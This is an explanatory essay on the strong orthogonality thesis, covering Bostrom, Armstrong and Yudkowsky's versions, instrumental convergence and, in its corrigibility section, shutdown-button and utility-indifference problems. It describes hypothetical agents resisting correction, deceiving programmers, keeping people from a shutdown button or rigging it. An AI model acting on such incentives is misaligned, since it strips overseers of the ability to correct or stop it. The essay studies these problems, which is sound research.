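# The strong orthogonality thesis: do arbitrary goals make an intelligent agent harder to build or run?

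## Intelligence, final goals and Bostrom's claim of possibility

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals are independent. If it is true, a machine could be extremely clever and still devote itself to something that people find pointless or appalling. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording in 2012. It has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, because it implies that a machine clever enough to do great harm may not be wise enough to refrain. The thesis also gives some reason for hope, since it implies that high intelligence in itself does not prevent people from building a machine that cares about human welfare.

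Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, holds a stronger version of the thesis, that an agent with a strange goal need not be harder to build or run than one with a sensible goal. This is easily confused with Bostrom's weaker claim that such an agent is possible.

### Agents, ends and means

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. It can be hard to tell whether a given system has goals. *General Purpose Intelligence* (Armstrong, 2013) uses an informal test, under which a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. Under this test,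 saying that a machine "wants" something describes where its behaviour leads and doesn't assume that it has feelings.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung) gives money as an example of an instrumental goal, since people want it for the things it buys.

The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It would pursue steel, electricity and factories only as means to that goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom used it as an example of a "completely arbitrary" sole goal for a superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He imagined that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake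 in designing the goal system, and the machine then, without malice, turns first the Earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Hardly anyone thinks a universe full of paperclips would be worth having, so this is a clear case of a morally empty goal, one whose achievement has no moral worth.

A utility function makes a final goal exact. It is a rule, written U, that gives each possible outcome a score. For the paperclip maximizer, U can simply be the number of paperclips that ever exist. Since an agent is rarely certain what a plan will lead to, it multiplies the score of each outcome by the probability of that outcome under the plan and adds up the results:

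expected utility of a plan = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

It then takes the plan with the highest total. Suppose that repairing an old machine will certainly yield 100 paperclips, while an untested machine has an even chance of yielding 300 or none. The expected scores are 100 and 150, so the paperclip maximizer chooses the untested machine. A different agent, whose U stops rising at 100 paperclips, would score the untested machine at only 50 and repair the old one. Both agents reason the same way and differ only in U. Tarsney points out that expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. He also warns that it is a substantive assumption about good means-end reasoning, and he doubts the argument that every sufficiently optimised agent must come to fit this model.

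The definition of intelligence matters a good deal here. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the ends are. A blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), compares this with how philosophers and economists judge rationality. Philosophers sometimes consider a person irrational if he greatly desires to count all the blades of grass in the world. Economists tend to ask only whether his preferences are orderly and his actions fit them. Bostrom is closer to the economists, but he also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

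Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because intelligence here means only skill at planning, and the man could still be a superb planner.

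Bostrom defines intelligence as means-end skill, which may look like winning the argument by definition. He argues that this skill is what matters for working out what a system would do. A machine might fail every philosophical test of reasonableness and still be very powerful.

### What the thesis of 2012 does and does not claim

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a position along one does not constrain the position along the other. He then restates the idea as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The hedges "more or less" and "in principle" both limit this claim.

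"More or less" allows for exceptions, and Bostrom gives some himself. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complex goal, since the goal takes up memory. For the goal to count as the agent's own, the agent must also connect it to its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An intelligent mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it has an urgent desire to be stupid.

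"In principle" is the more important hedge. Each point on the imagined graph stands for a logically possible agent, which leaves open whether anyone could build that agent, would want to, or might produce it by accident. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary final goal, or a goal that respects human beings, even for engineers who already knew how to build the intelligence.

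Many discussions overlook this limit. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who move from theoretical possibility to claiming that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Critics can make the same mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from values because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that paperclip scenarios are "highly unrealistic". This may be a good reason to expect evolved minds to have certain values, and Bostrom agrees that an evolved alien would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring. But he claims that an artificial mind need not care about any of these, and a fact about how evolution made minds does not refute that.

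In his 2012 paper, Bostrom says that it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals than one with human-like values and dispositions. His examples of simple goals are counting the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), calculating the decimals of pi forever, and maximising paperclips. He repeats the point for pi in his conclusion, calling the task "probably technically easier". He explains the reason at more length in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), where he imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. Defining it through other human concepts does not help, because the definition has to end in things such as mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

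All this concerns difficulty, which the possibility thesis does not cover. The thesis would be true whether a paperclip maximizer took a thousand times as much work to build as a benevolent machine or a thousandth as much. The remark also covers only the work of getting a goal into a machine, not how well the machine will think once it has the goal. And it ranks goals by simplicity, not by strangeness or moral emptiness. A goal about pi is very simple by this measure because pi already has a mathematical definition. A goal about paperclips is less simple, since no programming language has a built-in term for them either.

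Agents with very different final goals can still have reason to pursue the same means, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximizer and a sand counter both have a reason to keep themselves in existence, because neither can pursue its goal otherwise. Both also have a reason to keep their present goals, and both would usually gain from better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it lost nothing by doing so. Instrumental convergence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only final goals, but how much it predicts is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom joins: that certain things would help to realise many different goals, and that many intelligent agents are likely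 to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. A paperclip maximizer has no such competing values, so this vivid example may be a poor guide to real systems. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but he also proves that in many situations considerations of power do not settle how an agent would rank its options.

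### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Bostrom described his own argument for the orthogonality thesis as brief. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to give a longer one. In an early draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong said he was responding to the instinctive reply that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and everything would be fine. He wanted people who say this to argue for it.

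Armstrong begins the published paper by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient or wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. He still allows impossible goals, since an agent can try to disprove a basic rule of logic even though it will fail. Armstrong also drops the claim that intelligence and goals vary "freely", because he is not sure how to define that for an agent that changes over time. Within these limits, the thesis becomes "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

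Armstrong argues for it first in the case of purely theoretical agents. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises whatever reward signal it is given, and one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment to extend the argument to agents that could exist. He imagines a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G, whose task is to design an agent that could exist in our world and would serve G as well as possible. Even though the designer is impossible, an agent of that design can exist if the design works in the thought experiment.

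The argument has a gap, because the super-agent would deliver the best real-world agent for G, but even the best one might be poor. If serving G somehow damaged a mind, every available agent for G would have a damaged mind. Armstrong responds by spelling out what a sceptic has to believe. A human society with huge resources, a million years and strong motivation to design an efficient agent with goal G would have to fail. So would a rich and highly motivated society that simply tried to achieve G itself. This is very hard to believe for paperclips, so the argument makes a strong case that a competent paperclip maximizer could exist. It does not show that such an agent would match an equally well-designed agent with some other goal.

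Armstrong also considers how people might actually build machines of human-level ability with arbitrary goals. If a design has an explicit utility function, the engineer can replace it with another. Many designs, including neural networks, have no such function, so he suggests other methods. One is to copy human motives, which already range from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. Another is to build a threat into the machine. People with a gun to their heads will put great effort into almost any task, and the gun does not change their intelligence. Similarly, one part of a program could measure progress towards G and punish or erase the rest of the program when progress stalls. The monitoring part need not be clever. Armstrong also suggests adding random noise to an agent to produce new goals. He admits that this would probably reduce the agent's intelligence somewhat,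 though further evolution might restore it.

He thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman machines, since people would reach them through some process of evolution or self-improvement that might not lead to every goal. He distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail. Under "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we create could have. Under "convergence", all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if designers saw it coming and did everything they could to prevent it. He allows that this is a weaker argument against incompleteness. His other main argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If a human-level machine with goal G could ask an Oracle what each of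 its options would lead to, the two together would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must therefore deny that people could ever build an Oracle.

Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build. In the draft, he said we could build human-level AIs "with any goal". In the published version, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, which he thinks keeps nearly all the practical importance of the original.

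Some of Armstrong's constructions are awkward. The threatened program carries a monitor that an agent with its own desire for G would not need, and the Oracle's partner has to pose its choices as questions to another system. This doesn't matter for Armstrong's purpose, because even a clumsy agent shows that such agents can exist. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference website, that an agent with such a goal need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". The remaining question is whether, if a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, it must be contrived, slower than its rivals, or blind to something that would otherwise have made it stop.

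## What the stronger claim says and which goals it covers

Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak form, which is close to Bostrom's claim, the fact that people can work out how to make paperclips implies that some possible agent makes them simply because it wants them. In the strong form, this agent also need not be complicated, inefficient or twisted, or have "any weird defects of reflectivity". Having no such defects means roughly that the agent can examine its own mind and goals as well as any other agent can.

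### The four denials

A paperclip maximizer could exist and still fall short in any of these four ways. Suppose the shortest workable design were a benevolent mind with ten million extra lines of code that turned every kind impulse into a plan for making paperclips. Bostrom's thesis would still hold, since the machine would be intelligent and would pursue paperclips, but Yudkowsky's would be false because the goal would have made the program much longer.

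Or the program might be short but slow, needing a hundred times as much computing power as a benevolent machine to find plans of the same quality. A program's length doesn't determine its speed. AIXI, for example, has a short formula, but no computer could run it.

Yudkowsky himself describes the defect of reflection. A paperclip maximizer might keep its goal only because something stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this blind spot might limit its intelligence. An agent that made paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot and could be far more intelligent. If minds work this way, the strong thesis is false.

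"Twisted" is the vaguest of the four words. Arbital uses it again when discussing an agent that predicts very accurately what people will say about right and wrong but is not motivated by it. Some philosophers would expect such an agent to need a special device to stop its moral knowledge from affecting its motives. Yudkowsky denies that it needs any "special twist of its mind". Armstrong's threatened program is twisted in a related way, since it works towards its goal only because another part of the program would otherwise erase it. That program might still be fairly short and fast, and understand its own situation perfectly well.

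The faults can overlap. For example, a wall between what an agent knows and what it does would take some code to build and some computing power to maintain. But an argument that rules out one fault may not rule out the others. Arbital's article also mentions an "ultraweak" form of the thesis, which allows all the faults. In this form, some possible mind has the goal, but that mind may be feeble, hard to specify or very unlikely ever to appear.

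Behind the four denials is a single positive claim. An agent that tries to bring about outcomes with high U has to answer the question of which policies lead to such outcomes, and Yudkowsky claims that its thinking involves no added difficulty beyond the difficulty of that question. A rough budget makes this easier to follow:

cost of an agent that pursues U = cost of intelligence in general + cost of stating U + difficulty of finding policies with high U + extra cost of U

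The budget is only a way of keeping track of the items. Yudkowsky does not write the claim as a sum, and the items come in different units, such as bits of program and hours of computing. The resources needed to specify U belong in the budget because nobody can ask which policies lead to high U without specifying U. The strong thesis is that the last item is zero.

### What counts as the difficulty of the goal

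Yudkowsky uses "tractability" to mean how easy or hard it is to find good policies for achieving a goal. He judges it by asking whether people could work out how to pursue the goal if rich aliens paid them to. They clearly could if the goal were to make paperclips.

One of Yudkowsky's intractable goals involves SHA-512, a standard procedure that turns any file into a random-looking string of 512 zeros and ones, called a hash. The only known practical way to get a particular hash is to keep changing the file and trying again. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants the hash of a digital description of the universe's quantum state to be all zeros as often as possible. Each try would have about one chance in 2^512, a number with 155 digits, of succeeding, and nobody could record the universe's quantum state anyway. His other example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd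 at once, which is impossible.

An agent could have either of these goals, but it would fail, as would anyone else who tried. This failure doesn't count against the strong thesis, which implies only that the agent can do as well as the goal allows.

Tractability is different from simplicity. The hash goal takes one sentence to state, but achieving it is hopeless. Putting a million numbered stones into one particular random order takes a very long list to specify, but anyone with the list and enough patience could do it.

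Yudkowsky restricts tractability to the problem of finding external actions that achieve external goals. A long-lived agent also has to work out how to keep itself pursuing U and what kind of successor would pursue U after it, but tractability in his sense does not cover these problems. Yudkowsky writes that if they turned out to be especially hard for every goal except kindness to all sapient life, they would "contradict the intuitive claim" of the thesis.

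He needs this rule because the strong thesis would otherwise be true by definition. Suppose every paperclip maximizer drifts towards kindness whenever it rewrites its own code, and can prevent the drift only by using nine tenths of its computing power to check each change. Most people would say that the strong thesis had failed. But without the rule, a defender could count the checking as part of the goal's own difficulty. The defender could then reply that being a lasting paperclip maximizer is just a hard goal, and that the agent is exactly as tractable as its goal. The same reply would work against any discovery, so we could learn nothing about minds from the thesis.

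Under this rule, the difficulty of self-maintenance counts against the thesis only to the extent that it depends on the agent's goal. Building a trustworthy successor, for example, may be hard for any agent. If it is equally hard for a benevolent machine and a paperclip maximizer, the difficulty comes with intelligence in general.

### One good design is enough

The strong thesis says that for each tractable goal, there is at least one possible design that pursues the goal without extra difficulty. Arbital rejects the much stronger claim that every design can take every goal. Its example is AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. AIXI-tl's goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would not be easy to rebuild it to pursue the creation of huge diamonds in the outside world. This limitation does not refute the strong thesis,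 because some other design may pursue that goal without difficulty.

A claim of intermediate strength is that there is a single design to which its makers can give any goal. Arbital separately lists a version of this claim, that people could feasibly develop at least one kind of advanced agent whose utility function they were free to choose. Such a design would be very useful to anyone who wanted to build a benevolent machine, but the strong thesis could be true without it, since each goal might have its own efficient design.

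The thesis requires only one good design for each tractable goal, so it is hard to refute by observing machines. A slow and muddled paperclip maximizer doesn't rule out a better one. A critic would have to show that, for some tractable goal, every possible design carries a penalty. This would take a theorem, or at least a well-supported explanation of why nobody could avoid the penalty. Refuting the weak form would take even more, since the critic would have to show that no design could pursue the goal competently at all.

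The thesis is also hard to confirm because it covers all tractable goals. As Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, points out in the comments on Arbital's article, one excellent paperclip maximizer would confirm it only for paperclips. He thinks that "human values" are a much more likely exception than paperclips, and that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news. If the thesis is false, kind agents could just as well be the ones that are harder to build or run, though people who hope it is false sometimes assume that intelligent agents would then tend to be kind.

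Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how large a penalty the thesis can tolerate. Yudkowsky proposed that it is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equally sophisticated technology. Christiano had assumed that 95% was not enough and that the relative efficiency should approach 100% as the agents become more sophisticated. A permanent 5% penalty would therefore pass Yudkowsky's test but not Christiano's. Yudkowsky's test is also looser than his own definition, since an agent that always loses 5% because of its goal faces some added difficulty.

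### Penalties and discounts

Yudkowsky's claim can be read as absolute or comparative. On the absolute reading, no tractable goal adds to the difficulty of building or running an agent. On the comparative reading, no goal suits intelligence better than another, so no goal makes an agent easier to build or run either. Yudkowsky's main definition, that there is no difficulty beyond that of finding good policies, is absolute. But he also writes that a clever enough paperclip maximizer would be at no disadvantage in its daily work compared with agents that have other goals, and his 95% test is also comparative.

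A goal might add less complexity or computation if it coincides with something that agents need anyway. For example, nearly every agent has reason to gather resources as a means to its goal. An agent that wants resources for their own sake doesn't have to work out what to use them for. If this makes it slightly simpler or faster than any agent with a further goal, the comparative reading is false. The absolute reading could still be true, because the paperclip maximizer would still need nothing beyond intelligence, a statement of its goal and the computation to work out how to make paperclips.

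So the comparative reading is easier to refute. A critic only has to find one goal whose best agent does better than the budget allows, even if no other goal carries a penalty. To refute the absolute reading, the critic has to find a goal that carries a penalty.

One of Christiano's examples shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened. He imagines powerful agents with many internal processes, some of which tend to multiply at the expense of the agent's overall goal, so the agent must constantly work to keep them in check. An agent that wanted only to expand its own influence might do less of this work and let its character change under competitive pressure. Christiano allows that every agent may need to do this work to behave competently at all. The work would then be part of what intelligence requires, and both readings would be unaffected. But if an agent could behave competently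 without this work and needed it only to stay faithful to its goal, the extra work would come from continuing to pursue U. Under Yudkowsky's own rule, that counts against him, so both readings would fail.

### Other meanings of "strong orthogonality"

Other writers use the same words for different claims. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) defines the strong and weak forms by the agent's environment. The strong form is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. The weak form is that each such pair is compatible in at least one environment.

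They argue against their strong form with examples from game theory. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI has nothing to gain by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this, so she treats it badly. If the AI could visibly change its utility function so that it became strongly averse to breaking the promise, Alice would trust it, and the AI would end up better off even by the standard of its old goal. The argument requires that the AI cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function.

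Miller and colleagues argue that how much of its original goal an agent keeps depends on how powerful the other agents around it are. They accept the full thesis for an agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably modify its goal somewhat. If many evenly matched AIs compete for scarce resources and the slightest weakness is fatal, Miller and colleagues expect each survivor to replace almost all of its original goal with whatever makes other agents treat it well.

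This doesn't show that Yudkowsky's strong form is false. Miller and colleagues do not dispute that an AI could have a goal as pointless as maximizing paperclips, and their AI gives up part of its goal because it has correctly worked out that doing so will produce more paperclips. Its difficulty comes from how others react to its goal. But the example does reveal a problem with Yudkowsky's definition. He restates the thesis as saying that an agent that wants high-U outcomes can be at least as good at achieving them as someone who is paid to achieve them. In a world where everyone attacks known paperclip maximizers, someone paid to make paperclips would outperform an agent that wants them. It seems more reasonable to attribute this to the attacks than to conclude that wanting paperclips damages a mind, so his original definition, which concerns only the agent's internal thinking, is the better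 one to use.

Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "statistically uncorrelated", so they read the thesis as saying that an agent's intelligence tells us almost nothing about its likely goals, or even that all goals are equally likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to this reading, and its author ran small polls to see how common it is. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an option about theoretical possibility instead.

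Yudkowsky's strong form is not a claim about how likely each goal is either. Even if every goal were equally easy to pursue, all the machines people ever build might be benevolent because their makers want them to be. If some goals were much harder to pursue, careless makers might still produce them as often as any others. A goal's likelihood depends on who builds the machine and how, including how they train it.

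### Goals that the thesis leaves out

Arbital's article opens with the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can pursue "any kind of goal", but the more exact definition covers only agents that use a function U to score outcomes. Some things people might call goals do not fit that description.

One example is circular preferences, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. No U can represent these preferences, because apples would have to score both higher and lower than plums. Someone who held them might pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the fruit he started with. It is hard to see how an agent like this could be very good at getting what it wants, since it is unclear what would count as getting it.

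Bostrom and Armstrong both treat wanting to be stupid as an exception. This goal is different because an agent can score outcomes by how stupid it is in them. An intelligent agent might even find the goal easy to achieve, though it would no longer be intelligent once it succeeded.

Yudkowsky gives a stranger example: an agent that wants to make paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. Two agents could make the same number of paperclips by the same actions, and only one of them might satisfy this goal, because their reasons differed. He excludes such goals because they require particular "cognitive algorithms and not just results".

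This exclusion is sensible because a goal that specifies how the agent must think naturally restricts how it can think. But the boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since an agent's mind is also part of the world, and a description of an outcome could include what happens in that mind. It may help to ask whether someone else could achieve the goal on the agent's behalf. For example, someone else could make paperclips for a paperclip maximizer but couldn't supply its reasons for making them.

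### Corrigibility

The hardest case is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps them. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too. Yudkowsky and Armstrong both co-wrote the paper.

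Instrumental convergence gives most agents a reason to resist correction. Adding penalties for deception doesn't remove that reason. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, and it would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception didn't cover.

Soares and colleagues study a small version of the difficulty. An agent acts once, its programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for the agent's normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function under which the agent

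- shuts down if they press the button
- has no reason to prevent them from pressing it
- has no reason to press it itself or to get them to press it
- builds only successors that also obey the button
- otherwise pursues U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If shutting down then scores much lower than working, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it scores much higher, the agent has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming.

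The agent must therefore expect the same score in both cases. A method called utility indifference arranges this by adding a correction to U_S, which depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a] − E[U_S | button pressed; a]

Here E stands for the expected score. The correction replaces the score the agent expects from shutting down with the score it would have expected from normal work. The agent then expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button, and it will shut down when someone does.

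This causes a new problem. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would take slightly longer. The agent will not spend any extra time on this, no matter how bad an unstoppable machine would be under U_S. Its expected score always equals E[U_N | button not pressed; a], and the machinery's response to the button makes no difference if nobody presses it.

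The agent also has a reason to manage the news. Suppose that U_N is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then remain unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the expected score given no press would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

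Soares and colleagues conclude that the problem is wide open and that solving it may require abandoning utility maximization. Their work has had a lasting influence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four authors worked. A later post, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, quotes a draft passage that gives the technical intuitions from this work as the real reason the institute is so confident that the problem is hard.

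Yudkowsky has since called deference an "anti-natural" shape for thinking, in a way that a simple utility function is not. He thinks corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than the whole of human value, but that almost any detailed way of thinking leads an agent away from deference. A person could accept a job on the condition of stopping when told to. If Yudkowsky is right, a highly intelligent agent would find it very hard to have the same disposition as a final goal, even though the disposition is fairly simple. This is awkward for the strong thesis because it looks like the kind of extra difficulty the thesis denies.

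One response is that corrigibility is not the kind of goal the strong thesis covers. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) discusses an AI whose goal is to be shut down. Such an AI will press its own off-button if it can reach it. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down, which Goldstein considers a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues do. Being shut down is an ordinary outcome, and the strong thesis covers it. A corrigible agent, by contrast, has to leave the decision about shutdown to other people and must not steer them towards either answer. This restricts how the agent may reason and influence others, as well as the outcome.

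Excluding corrigibility from the thesis is partly justified. Yudkowsky has a general reason for limiting the thesis to goals about results, and that limit also excludes the odd paperclip example. The failures that Soares and colleagues found were failures to write down a suitable U, so they do not show that an agent with a suitable U would think badly. If no U can express corrigibility, the thesis excludes it for much the same reason that it excludes circular preferences.

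But part of corrigibility does concern results, such as whether the heavy machinery stops when someone presses the button. The requirement that successors obey the button also resembles the question of what kind of successor would pursue U, and Yudkowsky says that special difficulties with that question count against his position. Whether corrigibility is classed as a method or a goal should not depend on whether it proves difficult or easy, and no one has settled which it is. The 2015 paper shows that certain constructions fail, but it does not prove that all of them must. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a post that proposes reducing the concept to a minimum, denies in its subtitle that corrigibility in subagents is anti-natural. It also mentions that Max Harms would make corrigibility the sole objective of a potentially superintelligent AI, which treats it as a goal like any other.

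The thesis is most defensible if it leaves out full corrigibility and applies only to what a machine tries to bring about. This makes it weaker, because it then gives no assurance that people could build a highly intelligent machine with any disposition they like, such as obedience or a refusal to manipulate.

### Is the thesis trivial or implausible?

Because of exclusions like these, one commenter on Arbital's article complained that people defend a "true-but-useless" version of the thesis but draw conclusions from a "useful-but-implausible" one, perhaps without noticing the switch.

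The commenter's main example is circular preferences. Defenders of the thesis say these don't count as goals. But a better understanding of intelligence might rule out other goals too, in ways nobody has noticed yet. The commenter thinks the thesis is probably false if "goal" means anything our present understanding doesn't exclude. If the word means only the goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology and distracts people from finding out which goals those are.

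Yudkowsky replied that all the arguments he knows of that depend on the thesis still work if it covers only agents without circular preferences, since a friendly machine and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible. He conceded that the argument from the sheer number of possible minds may be too crude to do more than guide intuition, because it would support circular preferences as well. He thinks the later arguments, starting with the one about agents preserving their goals, don't have this problem.

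The commenter was not satisfied, and compared the thesis to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are infinitely many whole numbers. A theorem rules this out for every whole number. The commenter expected there to be theorems showing that sufficiently high cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

The charge of triviality is fair against anyone who decides which goals count only after seeing which ones cause trouble. A defender of the thesis can instead decide in advance to include every goal that scores outcomes consistently, places no conditions on the agent's own mind, and could be pursued using a plan that somebody else worked out. This description does not guarantee that an agent with such a goal would be as simple or efficient as any other, so the thesis is not a tautology. It might be false, and a theorem of the kind the commenter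 expected could show that. But the commenter did not offer one, and an expectation that such theorems exist is weak evidence about the goal of making paperclips in particular.

Another of the commenter's objections is harder to answer. Yudkowsky's argument from tractability seems to be about how difficult it is to accomplish different goals, and the commenter pointed out that this is not the same as how difficult it is to hold them. Yudkowsky's own definition of tractability makes the same distinction, since it excludes the work of preserving a goal. A clever agent could work out how to fill a warehouse with paperclips, but that doesn't settle whether having this goal would make the agent harder to build or run.

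## Arguments from the range of possible minds, from Hume and from payment

Arbital lists several arguments for the orthogonality thesis, ordered roughly by when they were first proposed and by how strong they are. The earliest is based on the enormous number of possible minds. Another draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The main case for the strong thesis is a thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips.

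### The number of possible minds

All human beings have a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a thalamus, so people who seem very different from each other still have much the same kind of mind. The term "AI" covers every possible mind design outside the small range of human designs, and Yudkowsky argues that these include minds with almost any kind of goal.

He supports this with arithmetic. Suppose a complete description of a mind takes a million bits, about as much data as a small photograph. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, a number with more than 300,000 digits. That gives 2^1,000,000 chances for at least one mind to have a given property, and one such mind is enough to disprove the claim that none does.

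The large number of million-bit strings doesn't by itself show that one of them describes an intelligent paperclip maximizer. Most of them describe nothing that can think. If each of N strings had an independent chance p of describing such an agent, the probability that none did would be (1 − p)^N, which is practically zero unless p is extremely small. But the chances aren't independent, because a single theorem can rule out every candidate at once, as in the sceptical commenter's example of prime factorizations. Counting strings can't show that no such theorem limits an intelligent agent's goals.

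Even if the argument works, it supports only the possibility thesis. The strong thesis also requires that a design exist, but that design must be no harder to build or run than the best designs for other goals. A bigger space makes it more likely that a mind with a given goal exists somewhere, without showing that the mind meets this condition. For example, a big enough space would contain a paperclip maximizer even if such a mind had to be twice as long as the shortest benevolent one.

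Arbital tests its own arguments by asking whether they would equally support the claim that some minds think 2 + 2 = 5. The counting argument fails this test. Among so many possible minds, some probably do believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but we would expect them to be weak, complicated to specify or damaged in other ways. Such a mind might load two crates onto a truck, then two more, and drive off expecting to deliver five. To avoid such mistakes, it would need a mechanism to keep the belief out of its practical arithmetic, which would make it harder to build or run. Someone who finds a final desire for paperclips as strange as this belief can accept the counting argument and still expect every paperclip maximizer to have a similar handicap. Arbital concedes that, for such a person, the argument supports at best the ultraweak form of the thesis.

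Yudkowsky still thinks the argument is useful because it counters people's tendency to imagine AI as a strange new tribe with its own tastes. They may guess, for example, that AIs will mostly want to be left alone. The size of the space of possible minds is a good reason to distrust any claim about what all AIs will want.

The argument from the range of possible minds supports much weaker conclusions about the machines that people will actually build. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, an online discussion that began with a request for arguments to use in a paper defending the thesis, Wei Dai pointed out that each way of building an AI limits the motives the AI can have. A digital copy of a human brain would start with roughly human motives, and he thought it seemed impossible to make one that wanted only to fill the universe with paperclips. Another commenter wrote that "there is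 no engineering process corresponding to a random dip into mind space." Neither point refutes the strong thesis, which requires only one good design for each goal.

The post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that strange minds are possible but denies the strong thesis for agents that have to compete and improve themselves. It argues that goals that naturally involve intelligence, keeping options open and learning about the world have a "systematic Darwinian advantage" over goals that don't. This is mainly a claim about which agents will survive. It would count against the comparative reading of the strong thesis if these goals also made thinking easier, as wanting knowledge for its own sake might.

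### Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and then, without explanation, switch to statements about what ought to be. He thought that nobody could derive an "ought" without starting from another "ought". For example, one can work out that it is sunny from facts about the sky, but to conclude that one ought to go outside, one also needs a premise such as "it is better to be warm than cold".

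Even if Hume is wrong about this, the argument for orthogonality requires only that we can answer some factual questions without considering values. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it is good to go outside, and how many paperclips a factory will produce without deciding whether paperclips are good.

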